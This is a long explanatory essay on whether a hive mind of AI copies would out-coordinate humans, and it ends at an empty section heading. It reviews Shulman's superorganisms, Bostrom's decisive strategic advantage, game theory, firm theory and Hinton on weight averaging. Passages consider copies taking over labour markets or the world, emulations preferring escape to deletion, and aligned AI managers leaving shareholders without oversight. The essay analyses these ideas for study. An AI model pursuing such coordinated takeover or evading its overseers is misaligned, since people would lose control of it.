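# Whether a hive mind of coordinated copies would hold a decisive coordination advantage over humans

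## What exactly is claimed about a hive mind of copies?

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a hive mind is a group of copies of one AI model that share the same aims and pool what they learn, so closely that the group behaves like a single agent. An AI model is a file, so anyone with the file and enough computers can run ten thousand copies at once, which nobody can do with a good engineer or a good general. Several writers have concluded that such a group would coordinate its members' actions far better than people do. Others answer that shared aims do not by themselves produce good coordination, or that poor coordination is not people's main limitation.

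The strongest form of the claim is roughly that a million copies of an AI system, each about as capable as a very good human professional, would act as one mind, and that no firm, army or state could keep up with them. On this view, the copies would waste no effort on supervision or bargaining, because none would have a career to protect or a private agenda. Whatever one copy learned, all the others would know within hours. Each could also guess what the others would do, because it would do the same.

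Hardly anyone defends all of that at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel comes close in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), where he imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs and which runs much more like "the product of a single mind" than any company can now. He gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. The strong claim can't be tested as it stands because it doesn't specify what kind of copies it concerns, what "coordination" covers or whom the group has to beat.

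### Where the idea came from

The idea began with uploads, also known as whole brain emulations, which are programs that mimic a particular human brain well enough to do its owner's job. In essays from 1994 onward, the economist Robin Hanson worked out what would happen if engineers could make them. He concluded that employers would keep copying good workers until wages fell to the price of the hardware. Carl Shulman (2010) added shared aims to this picture in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. His superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's goals. He made the same case for intelligent programs in general in a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Hanson was not convinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming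 Bias, he raised the objection that matters most here, which is that agents with identical values can still coordinate quite poorly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the idea its best-known wording in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, and listed this shared goal among the advantages of digital minds, along with easy copying and memory sharing.

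Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) considers how such a group would arise from trained AI systems. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work a person can. Ngo argued that even if developers train only one AGI, they will have strong incentives to copy it, and if the work produces new knowledge, they will gain by letting the copies communicate. He called the result a collective AGI and distinguished it from a single system whose modules a developer trains together towards one objective, and from a network of specialised AI services. The members of a collective AGI are each generally intelligent, can swap roles and may start out identical, and they cooperate because it suits each of them.

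Ngo thought a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal ability, since its members might have conflicting goals. He also thought that parts trained together work together more efficiently than separate minds do. On his account, this is why doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than giving that person a partner. Copies of a system that was trained alone could also be awkward to retrain as a team. When many agents work on one task, it is hard to tell whose action earned the reward, and one agent's clumsy first attempts at a new skill can lower the whole group's score, which teaches that agent to stop trying. However, a collective can redesign its own rules for sharing information, which is much easier than changing a brain. In the comments under the post, Ngo doubted that easier coordination would matter much compared with the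 differences in intelligence between AGIs.

Patel's essay, written with the economics researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applied the idea to companies. Not everybody expects the first powerful collectives to consist of copies. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that we should take seriously the possibility that general capability appears first in groups of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. Such a group might coordinate well, but it could not rely on its members being alike to do so.

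### What counts as a copy

Today, copies of an AI model are running instances that share the same weights, but each has its own input. The weights are the numbers in the model's neural network that store what it has learned. When two people talk to the same model, for example, the same weights process two different conversations. The weights normally stay fixed during a run, so anything a copy finds out exists only in the text it is processing, and is lost when the run ends unless it is saved. Two copies with identical inputs may still give different answers, because the model produces probabilities for the next word and the software usually picks from them at random.

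Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's post, listed nine degrees of sameness between AIs, from programs that are identical bit for bit to programs with different architectures. Two fresh conversations with one model belong near the identical end of his list, since they use the same network but share no memory. If a user splits one conversation in two halfway through, the branches are closer still, because they share a memory of everything before the split. Hobson doubted that the line between "one AI" and "several AIs" marks any real boundary in nature.

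How much information the copies share matters more for coordination. Separate copies cannot communicate, so they can rely only on thinking alike. Communicating copies exchange messages or files but keep separate memories. Most of the teams of AI agents that companies run now are of this kind, where an agent is an AI model that is given tools and a task and can take many steps on its own. Merged copies pool what they learn into one memory or one set of weights, and only they are a hive mind in the full sense. Bostrom pictured a billion copies that synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned up to an hour ago. Even these copies learn separately between synchronisations, so how merged they are depends on how often they synchronise, and a group that does so once a year is barely merged.

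People often confuse claims about merged copies with claims about separate or communicating ones. The most impressive arguments concern merged copies, while nearly all the experiments concern the other two kinds. We therefore can't refute a claim about merged copies by pointing to a team of agents that coordinates badly in 2026, or use a thought experiment about merged copies to establish what a thousand instances of a current model can do.

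### Four things that go by the name of coordination

Suppose a bank gives a thousand copies of one model the job of rewriting its old software. The copies share the goal of making the new program work, but they still have to choose compatible actions. If half of them write dates with the day first and half with the month first, the parts will not fit together. They also have to pool their knowledge, so that when one copy discovers errors in an old table of accounts, the rest find out. And they have to divide the work, so that forty copies do not all write the login page while none works on the tax rules.

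A group can do well at any one of these and badly at the others. A team of devoted volunteers, for example, can be badly organised. Yet writers on copies often fail to keep them separate. When Bostrom wrote that a copy clan "would avoid such coordination problems", he was referring to problems that arise because it is nearly impossible to get a large group of people to share one purpose, not to coordination in general. He discussed the sharing of memories under a separate heading. The LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* attributes better collaboration to identical weights, on the grounds that further training that suits one copy can be applied to all of them and that every copy can understand what another writes. That argument is about pooling knowledge and leaves open how the copies would divide the work.

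### Three small games

Game theory can precisely describe the difference between having common aims and coordinating. In each game below, two players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Each cell lists the payoff to the player who picks the row, then the payoff to the player who picks the column.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of conflicting interests.

| | Other helps | Other shirks |
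|---|---|---|
| Help | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Shirk | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by shirking, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other helps and 1 instead of 0 if the other shirks. Two self-interested players therefore both shirk and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had helped. If both players instead care only about the total, the payoff to each becomes the sum of their two original payoffs.

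| | Other helps | Other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 6 | 5 |
| Shirk | 5 | 2 |

Helping is now the better choice in both columns, and the dilemma is gone. Shulman and Bostrom are right about this much: where people lose out because each looks after himself, copies with a common aim would not. (With other numbers a remnant can survive. If mutual shirking paid 3 each and mutual help 4 each, the totals would be 6 and 8, against 5 for a mismatch, and a player who expected the other to shirk would do better to shirk too.)

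In a coordination game the players win by choosing the same action. The date format is a case of it.

| | Other writes day first | Other writes month first |
|---|---|---|
| Day first | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Month first | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the players' interests already agree perfectly, so there is no selfishness to remove. They can still fail to coordinate, because two outcomes are equally good and their shared aim doesn't favor either. Players who choose at random fail half the time, however devoted they are to each other. A message, a convention, or a habit of thought helps if it leads both to the same answer.

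A divergence game turns this round, and the players win by choosing different actions.

| | Other takes login page | Other takes tax rules |
|---|---|---|
| Login page | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tax rules | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here too, the copies share the same aims, but those aims don't determine what each copy should choose, and this time thinking alike does harm. Two copies that receive the same input and use no randomness will always make the same choice, so they win every coordination game and lose every divergence game, where their choices must differ. The problem gets worse with more copies. If ten copies each choose one of ten tasks at random, the chance that every task is taken is 10!/10¹⁰, about one in 2,800, and on average three or four tasks go undone. A shared list of who does what would solve this. Copies that communicate can write such a list, although choosing which copy writes it is itself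 a small divergence game. For copies that can't communicate, an operator can solve the problem beforehand by giving each one a different number.

Hanson's objection is that common aims solve the prisoner's dilemma but don't help with the other two games. How much this weakens the case for a hive mind's advantage depends on how often real work resembles the prisoner's dilemma rather than the other two.

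### Better than whom, and by how much

Groups of people already beat individuals at many tasks. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, lists some of the ways they do it, such as trivia teams choosing the answer the group finds most credible and markets combining what many traders know. So if a thousand copies outperform one programmer, that shows very little about copies in particular.

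A firm is a more informative comparison, provided the two sides are evenly matched. A million copies might outperform a company of a thousand people because there are more of them or because they work faster. A win for the copies can be credited to coordination only if both sides have equal numbers, skill and speed. In practice the sides would not be equal, since copies may be cheap, and someone worried about the outcome will care about the copies' total advantage. But that worry is partly about numbers and should be described that way.

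Humanity as a whole is the hardest opponent for a hive mind. Bostrom sets a "civilization baseline" at the combined intellectual capability of all people as of about 2014, and a "human baseline" at that of one representative adult with modern tools. Near the upper end of this scale is what he calls collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together do far better than any mind or organisation that exists today, and do so in a wide range of broad fields. A system can meet this definition without good coordination. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with a million times Earth's population and the same means of communicating and organising, which qualifies through numbers alone. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The definition doesn't require wisdom either, and Bostrom allows that such a system could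 get a few key questions wrong and collapse.

The claim also needs to specify the size of the advantage. A competitive edge means that the group wins more often than its rivals, as a company with lower costs does. A decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for a lead, in technology and other assets, large enough to achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the winner may have to be safe from later attacks too. A decisive advantage is far larger than a competitive edge, so evidence for an edge is often weak evidence for a decisive advantage.

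All of these comparisons are matters of degree, because a firm is already a partly coordinated collective. It uses contracts and wages to bring aims into line, standards to make actions compatible, meetings and manuals to spread knowledge, and job titles to divide work. The explainer *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, as long as the work splits into many human-sized pieces. But a corporation is also slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react immediately, but only with one person's intelligence, while the company's intelligence went into procedures that may have taken months or years to set up. A group of copies would need procedures too. Its advantage over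 the firm is the reduction in conflicting aims, mismatched actions, unshared knowledge and duplicated work, minus any new losses that come from its members being so alike.

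## What would an organisation gain if all its members wanted the same thing?

Employers spend a lot of money on bonuses, supervisors, expense audits and contracts to get people to pursue aims that are not their own. An organisation whose members all wanted the same thing could drop much of this, which is the saving people usually have in mind when they predict that copies would work well together. Shulman thought a group of copies could gain more by doing things to its own members that self-interested workers would never accept.

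### Shulman's argument, step by step

His argument is about emulations and starts with fatigue. People's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they produce nothing while they sleep. The operators of an emulation could save its state at regular intervals, find out when it was working best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came in. They would delete the copy when it finished and start a fresh one for the next task. Suppose, for illustration, that an emulation works at its peak for two hours a day, at half that rate for eight, and not at all for the other fourteen. It does the equivalent of six peak hours in twenty-four, so a chain of peak copies on the same hardware would do four times as much. Shulman guessed that output might rise severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, one emulation would first learn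 what the job required, and the operators would then save its state again and start copies from there.

This method requires deleting an enormous number of emulations, and one that cared about its own survival would rather escape. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion because another copy would carry on the work. Shulman did not think this required an exotic psychology, since some people already believe that a replacement with the same memories and character would be as good as surviving. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to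 each other. If A creates B and C and cares about both equally, A will probably get more of what it wants if each of them also cares about both equally.

Shulman gave training even more weight, because its gains could accumulate. Experimenters could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, test the results, build the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest to free the hardware. They could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would damage the emulation, so these experiments are practical only if the experimenters can delete the failures. Some of the lessons would work only on the mind they had studied. Shulman pointed out that the more the lessons are specific to that mind, the bigger the lead of a group made up of its copies.

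The same approach can produce loyal workers. A company that hires a thousand people has to judge a thousand characters. A company that makes a thousand copies can examine one saved emulation very thoroughly, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and every copy then starts out with the same motives. The cost of the examination per worker shrinks with each copy. (If the examiners miss a flaw, though, every copy has it.)

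Different experiences could change the copies' motives over time. Shulman proposed replacing each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state before its values drift. He imagined an entire army, bureaucracy or police force run this way.

Competition would favour groups that could do all this. Once copying has pushed wages down to the price of the hardware, as Hanson expected, a lineage with even a modest advantage can outbid its rivals for that hardware, and self-concerned emulations that live on wages can no longer pay to keep running. Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their own improvements. An improved emulation that copied itself without limit would drive down its own wages, and patents would be hard to enforce against pirates, but a group with stable shared values could limit its own copying. Governments might try to regulate this, but Shulman thought such economies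 might double in size every few weeks, so a country with strict rules could soon fall far behind one without them. He also discussed how rivalry between such countries could lead to war.

Little of this is coordination in the sense of fitting actions together. Working from a peak state raises each worker's output, and shared aims matter there only because they secure the worker's consent. Today's AI models already run in roughly this way, since every run starts afresh from the same weights. Their developers therefore have most of this benefit already, and AI copies would gain little more of it by becoming a hive mind. Holding back is different, because the copies' shared aim lets them escape a prisoner's dilemma by not undercutting one another.

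### A company staffed by copies of its chief executive

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* applies similar reasoning to AIs and to management. His example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, write the strategy for every product, review every change to the code, answer customers and conduct every negotiation. The company could also copy a small team that has worked unusually well together, with its members' complementary skills, and assign a copy to each of a thousand projects.

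Human companies can't clone themselves. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional corporations don't do this and take over every market. Branwen answered that corporations are made of people, who can't be copied, so a company may not even manage to reproduce itself over time.

Patel's imagined firm, to which he gave only a one-in-four chance, has no principal-agent problem, which is the loss that arises when someone acting for another has different aims or information. For example, a salesperson may recommend whatever earns the largest commission. Patel includes both employees who work for something other than the company's profit and employees who lack the judgement to see what matters most. Shared aims would fix only the first problem. The firm avoids the second because it copied a good executive. If it had copied a mediocre one, his mediocre decisions would now reach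 every department.

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, had already made a more general version of the argument. Many industries have large economies of scale, yet companies stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. If all the workers were AGIs that served the chief executive's intentions, the company could grow much bigger, because it would avoid nearly all the costs that come from differences in values, such as monitoring and auditing, costly signalling (spending effort on proving one's worth), and trades that fall through because one side knows more than the other. He saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not control a whole economy, and he thought some countries might nationalise everything to try it.

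Whether companies would grow that much depends on why they stop growing now. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) gives the classic answer. Markets can coordinate production through prices, but firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers must find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. The firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. The internal cost rises with size because managers have more to organise and make more mistakes about where to put people and money.

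Loyal copies would lower a firm's internal costs, so on Coase's theory firms would get bigger, other things being equal. But a firm's size depends on how its internal costs compare with the cost of using the market, and AI could lower both. If AI agents can also compare suppliers and negotiate contracts very cheaply, a company has less reason to bring its suppliers in-house. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The nature of the firm*, Yochai Benkler built on Coase in 2002 to discuss new forms of organisation after the internet had lowered transaction costs. Coase also expected internal costs to rise with the distance between a firm's activities, the differences between them and the likelihood of price changes, and a perfectly loyal workforce would still have these difficulties.

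Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, also predict larger firms, but for another reason. In their model a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might run two cafés in a franchise. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together rather than hers alone. Let α be the fraction of the value of her effort that she could realise without headquarters. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. If headquarters owns the cafés, the part of the manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. If she owns her own café, it is 1/6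 + α/2. Headquarters' own incentive is never weaker under central ownership, so central ownership is sure to be better when λ/6 is the larger of the two, which means when

λ > 1 + 3α.

For example, if a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, directing the cafés together would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI favours central ownership because it turns local knowledge into transferable data and lets headquarters process far more of it. In an early example they give from the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

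The managers in this model, however, are self-interested. If they cared only about total profit, it would not matter who owned the café, because each would put in the right amount of effort anyway. The model predicts bigger firms because headquarters knows more, so it is not evidence for the value of common aims. The paper also describes limits that would remain in an economy run entirely by AIs. Nobody can foresee every situation, and signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions on its own.

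Patel doesn't think that one giant firm is inevitable. Following Branwen, he argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide, and that a firm that grows too large risks losing touch with the market. A firm whose departments all agree could lose touch more easily than one in which somebody objects.

### What happens to an instruction on its way down

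Loyal people can still misunderstand their instructions. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that this limits the size of firms. Each added level of management puts senior managers further from the facts, and one more person has to relay their instructions. Williamson called the result control loss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote his remark that it occurs even when subordinates' objectives match those of their superiors perfectly. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

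In Williamson's model, a subordinate carries out a fraction a of a superior's intentions. In a firm with n levels, an instruction is passed down n − 1 times, so if a is the same each time, the lowest level carries out a fraction aⁿ⁻¹ of the top level's intentions. The table below illustrates this with invented values of a.

| Layers of delegation | 90% preserved at each | 95% preserved at each | 99% preserved at each |
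|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 9 | 39% | 63% | 91% |

Five layers of delegation are enough to reach 100,000 workers if every manager has ten subordinates. According to Canbäck's 2002 thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, no business in the United States had more than ten levels of hierarchy at the time of the research, which is equivalent to nine layers of delegation.

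Small improvements at each layer add up, since passing on 99% of an instruction instead of 90% raises what survives five layers from 59% to 95%. How much of that improvement common aims would provide depends on why a tenth of the instruction gets lost at each layer. If half of that loss comes from people pursuing their own interests and half from misunderstanding, common aims raise the figure at each layer only to 95%, and 77% survives all five. To reach 99%, the copies would also have to understand each other very well. They might, since they use words in the same way, but that would be a benefit of thinking alike rather than of wanting the same thing.

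A firm could also remove layers of management. If each manager could handle a hundred subordinates instead of ten, three layers would reach a million workers, and 73% of an instruction would survive even if each layer still passed on only 90% of what it received. Patel suggests something like this with his copied executive, who has as much attention as the company will pay for. But the copy that runs the Brazilian office doesn't know what the copy at headquarters decided this morning until someone tells it, and part of the message can be lost in that handover as in any other.

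Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They simulated how the quality of communication changes over time and concluded that every organisation, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that those in charge no longer have the information to find out what is going wrong. I would not apply this to copies, because the argument depends on people garbling part of every message and nobody repairing the damage further down. Software can send the original instruction to all hundred thousand workers word for word. The workers may still interpret the same words differently when they apply them to a case the author hadn't thought of.

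### Hanson's reply

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much". He answered nearly every step of Shulman's argument, and some of his answers weaken it more than others.

Shulman can only partly answer his general objection that perfectly matched values are consistent with poor coordination. Saved states help, because an operator can brief one emulation on the plan, the file formats and the division of the work, then copy it a thousand times and number the copies so that they don't all start on the same task. But the briefing settles only what its author foresaw. When something unexpected happens, loyal copies in different places may respond in incompatible ways, and nothing in Shulman's argument rules this out.

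Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. He compared this to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough food. Some selection would favour emulations that accept such deals peacefully, but accepting them would require much less than devotion to a superorganism. Emulations also need property rights anyway, to stop unrelated ones from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rights among copies of one emulation would take little extra effort.

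Shulman can answer part of Hanson's objection. He claimed an advantage especially where formal legal methods are unavailable, such as in software piracy and political action. A contract that ends in the worker's deletion also depends on enforcement, since the worker may change its mind on the last day. However, if contracting emulations can also work from their peak state and delete failed experiments, as Hanson's point implies, the superorganism's advantage is much smaller. It loses its severalfold lead in output over them but still saves the cost of enforcing the contracts.

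The objection about specialisation is harder to answer. Hanson argued that a group will innovate much less if its operators only ever make short-lived copies of one central emulation. Copies that stay with different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations back into one mind. The emulation that does best on average across all tasks may be much worse at each of them than the best specialist. For example, if one template scores 80 out of 100 at law, accounting and engineering, and three specialists each score 95 in their own field, the group that uses only the template scores 15 points lower in all three fields.

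Shulman could reply that a superorganism could keep three templates, since he already allows operators to save a new state after an emulation has learned something. But then the examiners have to test three sets of loyalties, and the templates have had time to grow apart. The resets also limit experience. If the operators replace a copy every week, its values can't drift far, but it can't become a veteran either. A group has to choose between experience and stable values unless it can keep what its copies learn without keeping what they have come to want, and Shulman's argument as he gave it offers no way to do that.

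Hanson suspected that Shulman thought of values as a small file that every part of a large mind could easily store. Hanson doubted that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. If the parts adapt to local circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. This seems right for copies that live long and learn a lot. It applies less to copies that are reset after an hour, since the resets are meant to limit such changes.

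Hanson's weakest objection is about loyalty. He argued that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably mean losing something else, such as mental agility. But people in a team also compete with each other for status, mates and food, so evolution would have kept some disloyalty in us even if perfect loyalty had no effect on anyone's agility.

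Hanson observed that winning systems often enforce shared values strictly on a small scale but achieve much less on a large one. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a team or a firm agrees more than a nation. If copying makes values easier to share, we should expect the groups that share them to get somewhat bigger, but that gives little reason to expect one that covers the world. In an addition to the post, Hanson allowed that at some efficient scale of training, all the workers in a range of jobs will be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that these copies will coordinate a bit better as a result. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which also draws on evolution, calls the vision of AI as a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption.

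The historical pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because no nation has ever been able to copy a citizen. Large-scale agreement may have been rare only because it was so hard to achieve. Even so, Shulman's argument from competition doesn't show that a single group would take over. It implies that superorganisms "of one sort or another" could take over an unregulated labour market, and that could mean ten thousand rival superorganisms. Each would be united internally but would have to bargain with the others, much as firms do now.

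### What conflicting interests cost firms today

The available estimates suggest that removing conflicts of interest would make companies only slightly more valuable. *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle* models self-interested managers who take part of their firm's net income as private benefits and make investment and financing decisions accordingly. Nearly all the loss comes from the half of firms where managers take the most. Managers there take 0.8% of net income on average, which lowers the total value of firms by 1.7%. The loss is 1.9% in booms and 1.4% in recessions.

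*Agency conflicts around the world* (2018) applies a model of financing decisions to 12,652 firms in 14 countries. It finds that agency conflicts are large and vary widely between firms, mostly because of differences in governance, ownership and other firm characteristics. About half of their cost is transfers from one party to another. The other half is value lost because the conflicts distort firms' decisions. If everyone had the same aims, the economy as a whole would gain only that second half.

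A firm of copies could save more than these figures suggest. They cover conflicts over how a company is run and financed, such as those between managers and shareholders, but leave out shirking, office politics and the hoarding of information among ordinary employees. They also include only the losses that remain after companies have paid for audits, bonuses and supervision, which loyal copies would make largely unnecessary. A full estimate would include all of this and could easily be many times 1.7%.

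However, firms also lose a lot of money through honest mistakes. *Principal Costs*, an essay on corporate law, distinguishes between conflict costs, which come from disloyal conduct, and competence costs, which come from honest mistakes. It points out that investors cause both kinds when they exercise control, just as managers do. Common aims remove only the conflict costs, so a company that failed because everyone sincerely believed in a bad product would also have failed with a staff of copies.

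Agreement among managers would not by itself end their conflict with shareholders. Patel expects the conflict to get worse, since the AIs running the company would know everything about it and the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". At present, shareholders can learn what is going on from a manager who falls out with the others and reports them. If all the managers are copies with the same aims, shareholders may have no such informant.

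## How much of what one copy learns can the others have?

Shulman's copies stay loyal because their operators keep resetting them, but every reset erases what a copy has learned. The group would lose much less if its copies could pass their knowledge on first. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who helped develop neural networks, argues that digital minds can share knowledge far better than people can, because they don't have to explain anything to each other.

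### Averaging what the copies learned

People have to explain what they know to each other. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes Hinton calling teaching someone quantum mechanics "a long, painful process". A physicist's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between her neurons. Nobody else's neurons connect in quite the same pattern, so her student couldn't use a list of those strengths even if a machine could produce one.

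Copies of one neural network do have the same connections. As Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, points out, thousands of identical networks can therefore study thousands of different datasets and share the results by averaging the changes to their weights. Suppose N copies all start with the weights w. Copy i studies its own data and works out Δᵢ, the change to each weight that would reduce its errors on that data. The copies exchange these changes, and all of them adopt

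w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.

If three copies compute changes of +0.3, 0 and +0.6 to the same weight, all three raise it by the average, 0.3. They do the same for every other weight, so they are identical again before the next round. Hinton calls this "very democratic" in a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

In the simplest kind of training, each copy changes its weights in proportion to the slope of its error: Δᵢ = −η∇Lᵢ(w), where Lᵢ is copy i's error, ∇Lᵢ is the slope of that error with respect to the weights w, and η sets the size of the step. The average of the slopes is the slope of the average error. So if the copies have equal amounts of data and average their changes after one step, the result is exactly the same as training a single network for one step on all the data.

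Developers already train large models this way, with many processors working on different parts of the data. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a lecture summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he imagines a thousand university students who each take a different course, keep sharing their weights, and all end up knowing every course.

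### Why a trillion bits is not a trillion bits of knowledge

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In the podcast interview, he says copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. That is about as much information as ten billion sentences carry.

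Speech conveys about 39 bits a second on average, according to *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). The study compared recordings of native speakers of 17 languages reading short texts aloud. It found that faster languages such as Spanish convey less information per syllable, so the rate is similar across languages (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, 2019). At 39 bits a second, a person would need to talk without a break for about 810 years to convey a trillion bits. The best fibre-optic cables can carry up to ten trillion bits a second, according to the forum post *Mindmeld*, so one cable could transmit the same amount in a tenth of a second.

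Hinton's claimed advantage varies from talk to talk. It is "millions of times" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* and billions of times in the lecture with the thousand courses. In another talk also summarised by Stellar Moments, he compares a billion bits with the 100 in a sentence, a factor of ten million. These ratios depend mostly on how many weights the model has. Copies of a model with ten times as many weights send ten times as many bits to share the same lesson.

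The number of bits in a message is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone learns from it. If a thousand copies all read the same page of a manual and then average their changes, they exchange a trillion bits and gain at most one page of knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, mostly the meanings of words. A trillion bits is 80,000 times as much, but the copies don't learn the equivalent of 80,000 languages in every round. *Mindmeld* quotes a paper by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that puts human sensory intake at a billion bits a second or more and a person's throughput at about ten bits a second. At that rate, the senses take in a trillion bits in under 17 minutes, and people keep hardly any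 of it.

A short message can be very useful to someone with the right background knowledge. "The test server deletes its files at midnight" may save a week's work for a colleague who already knows what a server is and which files matter. Copies of one model share nearly all their background knowledge, so short messages are often enough. Text works worst for skills that are hard to put into words, such as spotting a tumour on a scan. A doctor can't fully describe how she does it, so her student has to look at thousands of scans too. Changes to the weights could transfer such a skill between copies without anyone having to describe it, and this matters more for the copies' advantage than the number of bits transferred.

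### What an average can lose

The copies match a single learner only if they average their weights after every small training step. If they spend a month on different jobs before averaging, each will have taken many steps from weights that the others never had, and the averaged model can be much worse.

One problem with averaging is that rare lessons spread slowly. Suppose one of ten thousand copies learns to recognise a certain kind of fraud, and nothing in the other copies' data bears on it. The averaging rule divides its proposed change by ten thousand. That copy can submit the same change in later rounds until the whole group has learned the lesson, but with steps of the same size this takes roughly ten thousand times as many rounds. If the group added up the changes instead, a lesson that all ten thousand copies had learned would move the weights ten thousand times too far.

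Lessons can also conflict. Suppose a weight starts at 0, and the copy that drafts contracts would do best with it at +1, while the copy that writes jokes would do best with it at −1. The average is 0, so neither copy gains anything. A Korean opinion article, OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), raises this problem against Hinton. The problem is less serious for copies that average often, because they learn much like a single network that studies contracts and jokes together. Such a network can often satisfy both demands by using other weights to tell the two kinds of text apart. Copies that train separately for a long time have no chance to find such a solution, because neither sees the other's data. This somewhat supports Hanson's doubt that specialised copies could easily merge back into one mind.

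Averaging also requires each weight to have the same role in both networks. The table below shows two tiny networks that subtract y from x. Each network has two middle units, multiplies each unit's output by a number, and adds the results.

| | First unit passes on | Output multiplies it by | Second unit passes on | Output multiplies it by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x | +1 | y | −1 | x − y |
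| Network B | y | −1 | x | +1 | x − y |
| Average of A and B | ½x + ½y | 0 | ½x + ½y | 0 | 0 |

Both networks subtract perfectly, but their average gives 0 whatever the input, because the units have swapped roles. Models that two companies trained from scratch would have this problem throughout, and they usually don't have the same number of weights. Fresh copies of one model don't have this problem, although they could develop it if they train apart for long enough.

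Engineers combine the weights of separately trained models using a technique called model merging. A simple method for specialists trained from the same original model is to calculate how training changed each one's weights, then add a fraction of each change to the original. This works better when the specialists have stayed close to the original and their training mostly changed different weights. Even then, engineers have to test whether the merged model still has every skill.

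### What copies share today

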